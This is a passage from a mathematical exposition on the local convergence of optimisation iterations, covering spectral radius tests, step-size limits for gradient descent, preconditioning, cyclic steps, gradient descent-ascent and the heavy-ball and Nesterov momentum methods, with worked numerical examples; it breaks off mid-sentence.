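When the spectral radius ρ(J) is exactly 1, the linear part preserves the size of the error in some direction, and the nonlinear remainder determines whether the iteration converges. Gradient descent with η = 1 gives the map x − x³ on x⁴/4 and x + x³ on −x⁴/4. Both maps have derivative 1 at the fixed point 0. For 0 < |x| < 1, the first map reduces |x| at every step, so 0 is attracting, while the second increases |x|, so 0 is not attracting. Cătinaş uses this pair to show that the condition ρ(J) < 1 is sharp.

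Convergence in the first case is slow. Squaring and inverting x − x³ shows that 1/x² rises by about 2 per step when x is small, so x(t) behaves like 1/√(2t) in the long run. Starting from 0.1, the orbit takes about 150 steps to reach 0.05 and about 5000 to reach 0.01. The second orbit is just as slow at first, because 1/x² falls by about 2 per step. It passes 1 after a little over 50 steps and then diverges quickly.

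For orbits to stay near a fixed point, it is thus necessary but not sufficient that all multipliers lie inside or on the unit circle, as *An elementary result in the stability theory* (1999) also shows by example. Multipliers on the circle are common in practice. A minimum with a flat direction always has a multiplier of 1, and a step size at the limit set by the sharpness produces a multiplier of −1.

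### Spectral radius zero and Newton's method

At the other extreme, when ρ(J) = 0, the iterates converge faster than any geometric rate. Newton's method, the map T(x) = x − H(x)⁻¹∇f(x), is the standard example. Differentiating a map x − A(x)∇f(x) gives a term containing the derivative of A, but this term vanishes at a critical point because it is multiplied by the gradient. The Jacobian there is therefore I − A(x*)H. *On the Convergence of Some Quasi-Newton Iterates Studied by I. Păvăloiu* (Cătinaş, 2015) proves this for general equations. For Newton's method, A = H⁻¹, so the Jacobian is I − I = 0.

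If J = 0 and the derivative of T changes at a rate of at most L, the expansion leaves only the remainder, and

‖x(t+1) − x*‖ ≤ (L/2)‖x(t) − x*‖².

This is quadratic convergence, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step. On Hofmann's loss from x = 2, Newton's method has errors of 1, 0.45, 0.15, 0.025, 0.0009 and 0.0000012. Gradient descent with η = 0.2 still had an error of 0.041 after five steps.

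The Jacobian of Newton's method is zero at any critical point with an invertible Hessian, whether or not that point is a minimum. This is why the method converged to the local maximum of Hofmann's loss in the earlier example. Where the Hessian is singular, Newton's method loses its fast convergence. On x⁴/4, it is the map x ↦ 2x/3, whose multiplier is 2/3, so it converges only linearly.

A spectral radius of zero does not require J = 0, and when J ≠ 0 a single step can fail to reduce the error. Cătinaş's example is the map (a, b) ↦ (a² − b, b²). Its Jacobian at the origin has one nonzero entry, off the diagonal, so both multipliers are zero. From (0, 0.1) the orbit goes to (−0.1, 0.01), (0, 10⁻⁴), (−10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸) and (0, 10⁻¹⁶). Every other step makes no progress, but the error still falls from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁶ in four steps.

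### How large is the neighbourhood?

To get the size of the ball that Ostrowski's theorem leaves unspecified, one needs to know how quickly the linear approximation deteriorates away from x*. Cătinaş supposes that ‖J‖ ≤ q < 1 in some norm, and that within distance r₁ of x* the Jacobian of T changes by at most L times the distance moved. The remainder is then at most (L/2)‖e‖², so one step multiplies the error by at most q + (L/2)‖e‖. That factor is below one when

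‖e‖ < 2(1 − q)/L,

so every orbit that starts closer than both r₁ and 2(1 − q)/L converges to x*. For the map x², which has a fixed point at 0, q = 0 and L = 2. The formula gives a radius of 1, which is exactly right, since an orbit that starts at 1 stays there. The derivative at that edge is 2, so the ball can include points where the map stretches small distances.

A loss with a known basin shows how good the estimate is for gradient descent. Let f(x) = x²/2 + x⁴/4, whose only critical point is the minimum at 0. The update is

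T(x) = x − η(x + x³) = x(1 − η(1 + x²)).

Each step multiplies x by the factor 1 − η(1 + x²). At 0 this gives the multiplier 1 − η, so 0 is attracting for step sizes below 2. The factor is always below 1, and it is above −1 exactly when |x| < R, where R = √(2/η − 1). If |x| < R, the distance from 0 falls at every step and tends to some limit c < R. By continuity, a step from c would leave the distance unchanged, which is possible only if c = 0. At |x| = R the factor is −1, and the orbit alternates between R and −R forever. Beyond R, the distance grows at every step and the orbit diverges. The basin of attraction is therefore exactly |x| < R.

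In Cătinaş's formula, q = |1 − η| and L = 6ηr₁. The radius is largest when r₁ makes the two limits equal, which gives √((1 − q)/(3η)).

| η | Multiplier | Estimated radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.577 | 4.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.577 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.577 | 1 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.132 | 0.229 |
| 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.041 | 0.071 |

For step sizes of 1 or more, the estimate is 1/√3, or 58%, of the true value. For small steps it is far too small, because it assumes that the remainder increases the error. When the multiplier is positive, the cubic term at first pulls x towards 0 as well.

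The spectral radius is a poor guide to the size of the basin. Step sizes of 0.1 and 1.9 both give ρ(J) = 0.9, so convergence near the minimum is equally fast, but their basins differ in width by a factor of 19. The basin at η = 1, where local convergence is fastest, is a third as wide as the one at η = 0.2.

Transient growth can shrink the neighbourhood of convergence even when ρ(J) stays the same. Suppose we add a quadratic term to the earlier matrix, so that T takes (a, b) to (0.9a + a² + 10b, 0.9b). Starting points on the positive a-axis converge to the origin whenever a < 0.1. But the starting point (0, 0.0015) diverges, because the 10b and a² terms together push a past 0.1 at step 18, after which a keeps growing. The safe distance along the positive b-axis is therefore almost 70 times smaller than along the positive a-axis. This exceeds the 39-fold growth of the linear part alone because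 the quadratic term adds to the growth.

Vu and Raich give a radius that accounts for this when J has a full set of eigenvectors. Let Q be the matrix with these eigenvectors as columns, and K = ‖Q‖‖Q⁻¹‖, which is 1 for a symmetric J and large when the eigenvectors are nearly parallel. If the remainder is at most c‖e‖², every start with ‖e‖ < (1 − ρ(J))/(cK²) converges. (The matrix with 0.9 and 10 has only one eigenvector direction, so this formula gives it no radius at all.)

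They also bound the number of extra steps caused by the remainder. For the scalar map ρa + ca², orbits from a positive start converge if a < (1 − ρ)/c and diverge above that critical distance. With ρ = 0.9, the linear approximation predicts 132 steps to cut the error by a factor of a million. Starting at 89% of the critical distance adds at most about 25 steps. This bound does not depend on the final accuracy, but it grows without limit as the start approaches the critical distance.

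Such formulas are hard to use on large problems, because finding L means maximising over a whole ball. Măruşter (2017), in *Estimating the Local Radius of Convergence for Picard Iteration*, proposes a test that needs no derivatives of T. It looks for the largest ball in which the inner product of x − T(x) and x − x* exceeds half of ‖x − T(x)‖². Expanding ‖T(x) − x*‖² shows that this holds exactly when a step brings x closer to x* in ordinary length. For gradient descent the condition reads

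∇f(x) · (x − x*) > (η/2)‖∇f(x)‖²,

and for x²/2 + x⁴/4 it reduces to x² < 2/η − 1, the exact basin. In Măruşter's experiments with maps of two variables, the resulting balls were close to the largest possible ones, which Măruşter found by running the iteration from a grid of starting points. The search is still a global optimisation problem, and the test fails at every radius for a map with transient growth, since some steps near x* then increase the distance. The attraction ball of the heavy-ball method therefore calls for a different norm.

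Once we know some ball inside the basin, we can use the map T to find the rest. Every orbit that converges to x* must enter the ball, so the basin consists of all the points that T sends into the ball after some number of steps. Balint, Kaslik and colleagues (2006), in *Methods for Determination and Approximation of the Domain of Attraction*, compute basins this way, by tracing the ball backwards under T. They treat the case ρ(J) < 1 ≤ ‖J‖ separately, comparing the state with its position several steps later instead of one step later. For the matrix with 0.9 and 10, that means looking 63 steps ahead, because t = 63 is the first time ‖Jᵗ‖, measured in ordinary length, drops below one.

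## What does the test say about plain gradient descent?

Gradient descent applies the map T(x) = x − η∇f(x). The derivative of x is the identity matrix I and the derivative of the gradient is the Hessian, so the Jacobian at a critical point is

J = I − ηH.

If He = λe, then Je = (1 − ηλ)e, so each curvature λ gives one multiplier, 1 − ηλ, with the same eigenvector. Because H is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues and n perpendicular eigenvectors. A small error is a sum of n components along these eigenvectors, and to first order each step multiplies each component by its own 1 − ηλ.

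### The largest step that still converges

A minimum is attracting if every multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means 0 < ηλ < 2 for every curvature. If all the curvatures are positive, the largest one sets the limit:

0 < η < 2/λmax.

When η exceeds 2/λmax, at least one multiplier is below −1 and the minimum is unstable. Orbits then diverge on a quadratic loss, though on other losses they may settle into an oscillation near the minimum. Negative curvature gives a multiplier above 1 for every positive η. Zero curvature gives a multiplier of exactly 1, so the linear test is inconclusive in that case.

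The condition depends only on the Hessian at the minimum, so the loss need not be convex elsewhere. Hofmann's loss curves downwards for |x| < 0.577, but its curvature is 2 at both minima, so both are attracting for every step size η below 1.

The loss can rise on some steps even when gradient descent converges to an attracting minimum. Hofmann proves that this loss falls at every step, from every start in the basin, as long as η ≤ 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.828. For η between 0.828 and 1, it can rise on the way. With η = 0.9, the orbit from 1.27 goes to 0.57 and then 0.92, and the loss goes from 0.094 to 0.114 and then 0.0065. A quadratic loss cannot rise when η is below the limit, because one step multiplies each direction's share of the loss by (1 − ηλ)², which is less than 1.

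### The best constant step

When 0 < η < 1/λ, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is positive, and the error in that direction shrinks without changing sign. The multiplier is zero at η = 1/λ. Between 1/λ and 2/λ it is negative, so each step overshoots and the error alternates in sign as it shrinks.

Since every curvature lies between λmin and λmax, one of these two extremes always gives the spectral radius. *Pursuing Optimal Stepsize in Adaptive Gradient-Based Quadratic Optimization* (2026) gives the result in two branches:

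- ρ(J) = 1 − ηλmin for η up to 2/(λmin + λmax)
- ρ(J) = ηλmax − 1 for larger η

The first branch falls as η grows and the second rises, so the best constant step is where they meet, at η = 2/(λmin + λmax). Substituting this value and dividing through by λmin gives

ρ(J) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

For large κ this is about 1 − 2/κ, so reducing the error by a factor of a million takes roughly 7κ steps.

This step requires knowing both λmin and λmax, and it leaves little margin for error because it is κ/(κ + 1) times the stability limit, or 99.9% of the limit when κ = 1000. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) lists η = 1/λmax as the popular choice, with a factor of 1 − 1/κ. For large κ that takes about twice as many steps, but the true λmax can be up to twice the estimate before the iteration stops converging.

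For a general loss, these factors describe only the last stage of convergence. They hold from the first step if the eigenvalues of the Hessian at every point lie between two positive numbers m and M. Then T(x) − x* equals (I − ηH̄)(x − x*), where H̄ is the Hessian averaged along the segment from x* to x. The eigenvalues of H̄ also lie between m and M, so each iteration with step size η = 2/(m + M) multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (M − m)/(M + m), wherever it starts.

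### An example with curvatures 1 and 10

Take the earlier loss with curvatures 1 and 10, now written f(x, y) = ½(x² + 10y²), where x and y are single numbers. One step takes (x, y) to

((1 − η)x, (1 − 10η)y).

The stability limit is 2/10 = 0.2. The best step size is 2/11 ≈ 0.182, which gives a convergence factor of 9/11 ≈ 0.818. The last column of the table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error from any start to at most a millionth of its original size.

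| η | Multiplier for x | Multiplier for y | ρ(J) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 684 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 132 |
| 2/11 | 0.818 | −0.818 | 0.818 | 69 |
| 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 132 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 | never |
| 0.21 | 0.79 | −1.1 | 1.1 | never |

At the best step size, 2/11, both errors shrink equally fast and y changes sign at every iteration, so the orbit zigzags across the valley. Increasing the step size by 4.5%, to 0.19, nearly doubles the number of iterations needed to reach a given accuracy.

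At η = 0.21 the error in y grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, but an orbit can look convergent for many steps if that error starts small. An orbit starting from (1, 10⁻¹⁰) comes within about 10⁻⁷ of the minimum near step 70, because x is shrinking. The y error keeps growing, and by step 242 the orbit is again at distance 1 from the minimum. Only orbits that start exactly on the line y = 0 converge.

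### Gradient flow has no step-size limit

Under gradient flow, the small-step limit of gradient descent, a small error along an eigenvector with curvature λ evolves as e^(−λt). This tends to zero for every positive λ, so every minimum whose curvatures are all positive is attracting.

One step of gradient descent corresponds to a time η, over which the flow multiplies the error by e^(−ηλ). The step instead multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, the first two terms of the power series for e^(−ηλ). For ηλ = 0.1, the flow's factor is 0.905 and gradient descent's is 0.9. For ηλ = 2.1, the case of y at η = 0.21, they are 0.12 and −1.1. Gradient descent overshoots here because it uses the slope at its starting point for the whole step, even past the minimum, where the slope has the opposite sign.

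The limit on η arises because each step uses the gradient at its starting point. If each step used the gradient at its endpoint instead, x(t+1) = x(t) − η∇f(x(t+1)), the factor would be 1/(1 + ηλ), which is between 0 and 1 for every positive η. But each step would then require solving an equation for x(t+1).

In the example, the flow takes 13.8 units of time to shrink the x error a millionfold, because the curvature along x is only 1. The curvature along y limits gradient descent to step sizes below 0.2, even after the y error has become negligible. Numerical analysts call such problems stiff.

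### Preconditioning changes the curvatures

With a preconditioner P, the Jacobian at a minimum is I − ηPH, where P is evaluated at the minimum, as with Newton's method. If P is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, then PH has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P^½HP^½. They are therefore real, and they are positive whenever those of H are. Each eigenvalue μ of PH gives a multiplier 1 − ημ. The stability limit, the best step and the convergence factor follow as before, with μ in place of λ.

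For curvatures 1 and 10, the ideal P is diagonal with entries 1 and 1/10. Then PH = I, and η = 1 reaches the minimum in one step. A rough guess also helps. Entries 1 and 1/5 give PH eigenvalues of 1 and 2, so the best factor per step is 1/3 and a millionfold reduction takes 13 steps instead of 69. Entries in the wrong order, 1/10 and 1, give eigenvalues of 0.1 and 10, which raises κ to 100 and the number of steps to 691.

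A full preconditioner has n² entries, too many for a large neural network, so practical methods often use a diagonal one. How much a diagonal preconditioner helps depends on how the Hessian's eigenvectors line up with the coordinate axes. The Hessian H with rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5) also has curvatures 1 and 10, but along the diagonals of the plane. Both diagonal entries of H are 5.5, so dividing each coordinate of the gradient by the matching entry only rescales the whole gradient and leaves κ at 10.

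### Steps that vary

Suppose gradient descent alternates between two step sizes, a and b. A critical point x* is fixed under both maps, so by the chain rule the Jacobian of the two-step map at x* is the product (I − bH)(I − aH). Its eigenvalues are

(1 − aλ)(1 − bλ).

The point is attracting if all of these eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1. The square root of the largest absolute value is the average factor by which the error is multiplied at each step. For a longer cycle, the product has one term per step.

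Alternating between maps can diverge even if each map converges alone, but gradient descent near a fixed minimum avoids this problem. The matrices I − η_tH all have the same perpendicular eigenvectors, so if each has a spectral radius of at most q < 1, the linear part shrinks every error at least as fast as qᵗ. The orbit on ½x² with rapidly shrinking steps converged to ½ because the product of its step factors is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)⋯ = ½.

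Some steps of a cycle can exceed 2/λmax. In the example with curvatures 1 and 10, suppose the steps alternate between 0.115 and 0.431, where the second is more than twice the limit for a constant step. Starting from (1, 1), the orbit goes to (0.885, −0.152) and then to (0.503, 0.503). The long step multiplies the y error by −3.31, but the short step has already cut that error to 15% of its size. The long step makes most of the progress in x. Every two steps shrink both errors to 0.503 of their previous size, an average factor of 0.709 per step, so a millionfold reduction takes 42 steps.

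These step sizes come from a 1953 result by David Young. Altschuler and Parrilo (2026) explain in *Stepsize Hedging* that n steps on a quadratic loss multiply the error in a direction with curvature λ by a polynomial in λ that equals 1 at λ = 0. The best schedule minimises the largest absolute value of this polynomial between λmin and λmax. The solution is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, and the step sizes are the inverses of its roots. For n = 2 and curvatures from 1 to 10, the roots are 5.5 ± 9/(2√2), or 8.68 and 2.32. A four-step cycle has an average factor of 0.617 per step, and longer cycles approach (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) ≈ 0.519. The number of steps needed then grows with √κ instead of κ.

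Young's schedule allows for every curvature between 1 and 10, but the example has only the two extremes. Someone who knows this can take steps of 1 and 0.1 instead. The first removes the x error and the second removes the y error, so every orbit reaches the minimum in two steps. In a direction with curvature 5.5, the same cycle would multiply the error by −2.0. In *Super-Acceleration with Cyclical Step-sizes*, Goujaud, Scieur and colleagues (2022) study Hessians whose eigenvalues fall into two separate groups, and find this pattern for a quadratic loss on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They prove that, for such Hessians, momentum with alternating step sizes converges faster than momentum with the best constant step size.

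On a quadratic loss, the order of the steps doesn't affect where a cycle ends, because the matrices commute, but it does affect the path. If the long step comes first, the orbit from (1, 1) passes through (0.569, −3.31) before it reaches (0.503, 0.503). On a non-quadratic loss, a path like this may leave the region where the linear approximation holds.

The one-variable loss 5x² for x > 0 and ½x² for x ≤ 0 has curvature 10 on the right and 1 on the left. Starting at 1, the long step lands at −3.31. The loss is flatter there, so the short step only moves the iterate back to −2.93, where the cycle ends. Smoothing the jump in curvature over a tiny interval would barely change these numbers. Iterates would then converge to the minimum at the predicted rate, but perhaps only from within a tiny neighbourhood.

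Altschuler and Parrilo (2023), in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I*, note that for κ = 10, two Chebyshev steps in either order can increase the distance to the minimum on some loss whose curvature always stays between λmin and λmax. They give the best two-step schedule for all such losses. For curvatures between 1 and 10, it is a step of 0.138 followed by one of 0.265, which still exceeds 0.2. Its worst-case average factor from any start is 0.796 per step, slightly better than the constant step's 0.818. Their longer schedules need a number of steps proportional to about κ^0.786, compared with κ for constant steps and √κ for Young's steps on quadratics.

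### Why the symmetry of the Hessian matters

A method can follow a vector field v that is not the gradient of any function. Its update is z ← z − ηv(z), and its multipliers at a point where v = 0 are 1 − ηλ, where λ runs over the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of v. For gradient descent the Jacobian is the Hessian. In general it need not be symmetric, so λ can be complex.

The standard example is the product f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to make it small and another chooses y to make it large. Generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a network that tries to spot its fakes, have this structure on a much larger scale. If both players take gradient steps at once, the update is

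x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx.

The Jacobian has rows (1, −η) and (η, 1) and eigenvalues 1 ± iη. Their absolute value, √(1 + η²), exceeds 1 for every nonzero η, so the critical point (0, 0) repels at every step size. Every orbit that starts elsewhere spirals outwards, and its distance from the origin is multiplied by exactly √(1 + η²) at each step. The distance doubles in 140 steps at η = 0.1 and in about 13,900 at η = 0.01.

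Different step sizes for the two players don't help. With constant steps a for x and b for y, the multipliers are 1 ± i√(ab), so the origin is unstable for every positive pair (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026, *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*). The continuous-time limit doesn't converge either, because x² + y² stays constant and the orbits are circles around the origin (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025, *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*). A finite step along the tangent of a circle always ends outside it.

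If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the Jacobian has determinant 1, and for η < 2 both multipliers lie on the unit circle. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, prove that alternating steps on such products stay bounded but do not converge.

A cycle of step sizes can also converge on xy, but only if some steps are negative. Shugart and Altschuler let x take a step of h while y takes −h, and then swap the signs. The two Jacobians have rows (1, −h), (−h, 1) and (1, h), (h, 1). Each multiplies some errors by 1 + h, but their product is (1 − h²)I. With h = 0.5, the orbit from (1, 0) goes to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, 0). They also prove that no schedule converges on xy if its steps are constant, never negative, or always equal for the two players.

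For a general complex eigenvalue, the squared size of the multiplier is

|1 − ηλ|² = 1 − 2η Re λ + η²|λ|²,

where Re λ is the real part of λ. This is below 1 only if Re λ > 0 and η < 2 Re λ/|λ|². For a real λ the bound is the familiar 2/λ, but a large imaginary part lowers it sharply. Adding 0.05x² − 0.05y² to xy gives each player a curvature of 0.1 in their own variable, and the eigenvalues become 0.1 ± i. The origin now attracts, but only for η below 0.198, and at the best step a millionfold reduction takes 2777 steps. A minimum with both curvatures equal to 0.1 would allow any step below 20, and η = 10 would reach it in one step on a quadratic loss.

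In minimisation, a critical point where all multipliers lie inside the unit circle must be a minimum, because the test then requires positive curvature in every direction. This guarantee fails for simultaneous descent and ascent. *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (Wang, Zhang and Ba, 2019) gives the example 3x² + y² + 4xy, minimised over x and maximised over y, where both multipliers at the origin are 1 − 2η. The origin attracts for every η below 1, although when x = 0, the choice y = 0 minimises the function over y instead of maximising it.

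## What does momentum change, near the minimum and away from it?

With its best constant step, plain gradient descent multiplies the error near a minimum by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step. Momentum with well-chosen parameters replaces κ in this formula by √κ. For κ = 1000, reducing the error a millionfold then takes about 320 steps instead of about 6,900. This gain is only certain on quadratic losses and close to a minimum. Further from the minimum, the heavy-ball method can cycle forever on some losses that gradient descent minimises from any starting point.

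### Two multipliers for each curvature

Take the heavy-ball state to be the pair (x, y), where y is the previous iterate. The update map is

T(x, y) = (x + β(x − y) − η∇f(x), x),

and its fixed states are the pairs (x*, x*) in which x* is a critical point. Let e be an eigenvector of the Hessian at x* with curvature λ, and suppose that the current error is ae and the previous one be, for two numbers a and b. To first order, the next error is

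((1 + β − ηλ)a − βb)e,

which again points along e. Errors along different eigenvectors therefore never mix, and the 2n × 2n Jacobian splits into n separate 2 × 2 blocks with rows (1 + β − ηλ, −β) and (1, 0). Lessard and colleagues obtain the same blocks by rotating the coordinates so that H becomes diagonal.

The two multipliers for curvature λ are the roots of

p(z) = z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β.

The eigenvalues have sum 1 + β − ηλ and product β. For η = 0.2, β = 0.9 and λ = 2, the characteristic polynomial is z² − 1.5z + 0.9, with roots 0.75 ± 0.58i. The position and velocity state gave the same eigenvalues earlier because v = x − y defines an invertible linear map between the two states.

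For β between 0 and 1, both multipliers lie inside the unit circle exactly when 0 < ηλ < 2(1 + β). The proof uses the values p(1) = ηλ and p(−1) = 2(1 + β) − ηλ. If either value is zero or negative, p has a real root at or above 1, or at or below −1. If both are positive and the roots are real, then either no root or both roots lie above 1, and likewise below −1. Two roots above 1, or two below −1, would have a product greater than 1, but the product is β, so both roots lie between −1 and 1. If the roots are complex, they are conjugates with product β, so each has modulus √β < 1.

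A minimum with positive curvatures is thus attracting whenever

0 ≤ β < 1 and 0 < η < 2(1 + β)/λmax.

Momentum raises the stability limit on ηλ, nearly doubling it when β is close to 1. On the loss ¼(x² − 1)², plain gradient descent with η = 1.5 moves away from the minimum at 1 when started near it. Heavy-ball with the same step and β = 0.9 converges to that minimum from nearby, since ηλ = 3 is below the limit of 3.8.

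### Complex multipliers have modulus √β

The roots are complex when (1 + β − ηλ)² < 4β, which is the same as

(1 − √β)² < ηλ < (1 + √β)².

Throughout this range the multipliers have modulus √β. The curvature and step size affect only their angle, and so how quickly the error oscillates as it shrinks. For β = 0.9, the range of ηλ is 0.0026 to 3.80, so a single step size can make the error shrink by the same factor, 0.949, in directions whose curvatures differ by a factor of more than 1,400. In plain gradient descent the multiplier is 1 − ηλ, so the factor varies with the curvature.

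Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023), in *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, call the parameters for which all curvatures fall in this range the robust region. Smaller steps belong to their lazy region, where the flattest direction sets the rate. That direction's multipliers are real and positive, and for very small steps the larger one is about 1 − ηλ/(1 − β), so momentum mostly acts as a longer step. With β = 0.9, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the larger multiplier is 0.9889, while plain gradient descent has 0.999, so the error shrinks about eleven times as fast. Steps larger than those in the robust region belong to their knife's edge region, where the steepest direction has real negative multipliers, one of which reaches −1 at the stability limit.

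### Polyak's parameters

How large a condition number can heavy-ball handle if the spectral radius must not exceed some r < 1? Both roots have modulus at most r when β ≤ r² and neither p(r) nor p(−r) is negative. Writing out the last two conditions gives

(1 − r)(1 − β/r) ≤ ηλ ≤ (1 + r)(1 + β/r).

Every curvature must satisfy this, so κ can be at most the right side divided by the left:

κ ≤ (1 + r)/(1 − r) × (1 + β/r)/(1 − β/r).

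With β = 0 the second fraction is 1, and the bound is that of gradient descent. The second fraction increases with β, and at the largest value allowed, β = r², it equals the first. Momentum therefore squares the condition number that a method can handle at a given rate. Solving κ = ((1 + r)/(1 − r))² for r gives the best factor,

ρ(J) = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1),

and the parameters that achieve it are

η = 4/(√λmax + √λmin)², β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))².

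For curvatures 1 and 10, Polyak's parameters for heavy-ball are η = 0.231 and β = 0.270, which give a convergence factor of 0.519. Plain gradient descent would diverge at this step size, since it needs a step size below 0.2. Young's cycles of step sizes approach the same factor as they get longer, but heavy-ball reaches it with constant parameters, though it has to store a second vector.

The optimum has a side effect. It places λmin and λmax at the two ends of the complex range, where the two multipliers merge: both equal √β for λmin and −√β for λmax. A 2 × 2 block with a repeated root has only one eigenvector, and its powers contain a factor that grows in proportion to t. Write r for √β. From a start at rest, where the previous iterate equals the current one, the error along the flattest direction after t steps is

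(1 + (1 − r)t) rᵗ

times its initial size, and along the steepest direction it is (1 + (1 + r)t)(−r)ᵗ. The extra factor doesn't change the spectral radius, but it does cost steps. For curvatures 1 and 10, a millionfold reduction takes 27 steps instead of the 22 that 0.519ᵗ alone would suggest. It also produces the transient growth described earlier.

Polyak's tuning is also sensitive to errors in the estimated curvature. Its step size equals 2(1 + β)/(λmin + λmax), so the stability limit is only 10% away when κ = 10, the same margin as for the best step of gradient descent. Near a repeated root, the multipliers also change very quickly with the curvature. If the steepest curvature is 10.5 instead of 10, heavy-ball's factor jumps from 0.519 to 0.829, while that of plain gradient descent rises from 0.818 to 0.909. A slightly larger β guards against such errors by widening the range of curvatures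 with complex multipliers, and it raises the factor only to √β.

### Nesterov's method

Nesterov's method first moves along the previous step and then takes the gradient there:

u(t) = x(t) + β(x(t) − x(t−1)), x(t+1) = u(t) − η∇f(u(t)).

Near a minimum the gradient step multiplies the component of u(t) − x* along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, so the polynomial becomes

z² − (1 + β)(1 − ηλ)z + β(1 − ηλ).

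The product of the roots now depends on the curvature, and complex multipliers have modulus √(β(1 − ηλ)). Steep directions therefore lose their oscillations faster than flat ones. The same argument as before, with the values of this polynomial at 1 and −1, gives a stability limit of

η < 2(1 + β)/((1 + 2β)λmax).

This limit falls from 2/λmax towards 4/(3λmax) as β goes from 0 to 1, whereas momentum in the heavy-ball method raises it.

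The standard parameters are η = 1/λmax and β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). In the steepest direction 1 − ηλ is then zero, and so are both multipliers. In the flattest direction 1 − ηλ = 1 − 1/κ, and the discriminant of the polynomial vanishes, because (1 + β)²(1 − 1/κ) = 4β. The repeated root is half the sum,

½(1 + β)(1 − 1/κ) = 1 − 1/√κ.

All curvatures in between give complex multipliers of smaller modulus, so ρ(J) = 1 − 1/√κ. For large κ, heavy-ball's factor is about 1 − 2/√κ, so Nesterov's method takes roughly twice as many steps. Lessard and colleagues also list the best parameters for Nesterov's method on quadratics, which give a factor of 1 − 2/√(3κ + 1).

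The table below compares the methods for curvatures 1 and 10. Its last column gives how many steps are enough to cut the error to a millionth of its initial value from any starting point with zero initial velocity.

| Method | η | β | ρ(J) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, best step | 0.182 | 0 | 0.818 | 69 |
| Nesterov, standard | 0.100 | 0.519 | 0.684 | 44 |
| Nesterov, best on quadratics | 0.129 | 0.471 | 0.641 | 38 |
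| Heavy-ball, Polyak's parameters | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.519 | 27 |

On a general loss, these factors hold only near the minimum. *Global convergence and asymptotic optimality of the heavy ball method* (Ugrinovskii, Petersen and Shames, 2022) restates Polyak's local theorem for heavy-ball, which requires the first two iterates to be close enough to the minimum.

### A strongly convex loss on which heavy-ball cycles

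For gradient descent, the local rate holds from any starting point if the curvature everywhere lies between two positive bounds, m and M. Let κ = M/m. A loss with the lower bound m is strongly convex, and its only critical point is its minimum. For heavy-ball, these bounds alone do not guarantee convergence from every starting point.

Lessard and colleagues found a counterexample in one variable. Its derivative is

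- 25x for x below 1
- x + 24 for x between 1 and 2
- 25x − 24 for x above 2

so the curvature is 25 except between 1 and 2, where it is 1. With m = 1 and M = 25, Polyak's parameters are η = 1/9 and β = 4/9, and the predicted factor is 2/3. An orbit that starts at rest at 3.3 goes to −3.2, 2.8, 0.36, −1.72, 2.13, 0.59 and −1.73. It settles into a cycle of three points near 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12 and never reaches the minimum at 0. Every start at rest between 3.07 and 3.46 ends in the same cycle.

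Each point of the cycle is an attracting fixed point of the three-step map. The curvature is 25 at all three points, so a small deviation from the cycle evolves by the same 2 × 2 block as a small error at the minimum. Both multipliers of this block are −2/3, so the minimum and the cycle have the same rate of attraction per step under the linear test. The starting point determines which one the iterates approach.

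To see how a cycle can survive, let λ̄ be the curvature averaged between the minimum and the current point, which here is f′(x)/x. The heavy-ball update on this loss is exactly

x(t+1) = (1 + β − ηλ̄)x(t) − βx(t−1).

On the cycle, λ̄ takes the values 25, 25 and 13.7 in turn. The block for each value has spectral radius 2/3, but the product of the three has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 because it returns the state to where it started. As in the examples of alternating maps, a spectral radius below 1 at every step doesn't guarantee convergence. Gradient descent avoids this problem on a strongly convex loss because each of its matrices I − ηH̄ shortens every error.

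Lessard and colleagues found this loss through a computer search for convergence proofs. They replace the gradient with inequalities that every gradient in the class satisfies, then solve a small optimisation problem to find a measure of the state that shrinks at every step. For heavy-ball with Polyak's parameters, the search succeeds only up to κ ≈ 18, so they looked for a counterexample above that value. For Nesterov's method, it succeeds throughout the range they tested, and the guaranteed number of steps is within a factor of 1.4 of that for quadratics. Nesterov had already proved a bound of √(1 − 1/√κ) per step for the whole class. At κ = 10 this is 0.827, no better than gradient descent, but at κ = 1000 it is 0.984, compared with 0.998 for gradient descent.

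Part of the trouble in the example is that the parameters are tuned for a curvature of 1, which the loss has only between 1 and 2. Ugrinovskii and colleagues point out that the averaged curvature λ̄ never falls below 13 in this example. When they compute Polyak's parameters from 13 and 25, the orbit from 3.3 converges to 0. They prove that the method with Polyak's tuning converges from every start if λ̄ stays between m and M and M/m is below 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.83. The theorem covers some non-convex losses and extends to several variables. However, the retuned β is only 0.026, so the method is close to plain gradient descent. The retuning also requires knowing how the loss behaves around a minimum that one hasn't found yet.

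If nothing is known about the lower bound, the known safe parameters are far more restrictive. Moalemi and Forbes (2026), in *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods*, assume only that λ̄ is at most M and never negative, that the loss has one critical point, and that the gradient does not fade to zero far from it. They prove that heavy-ball then converges from every start if

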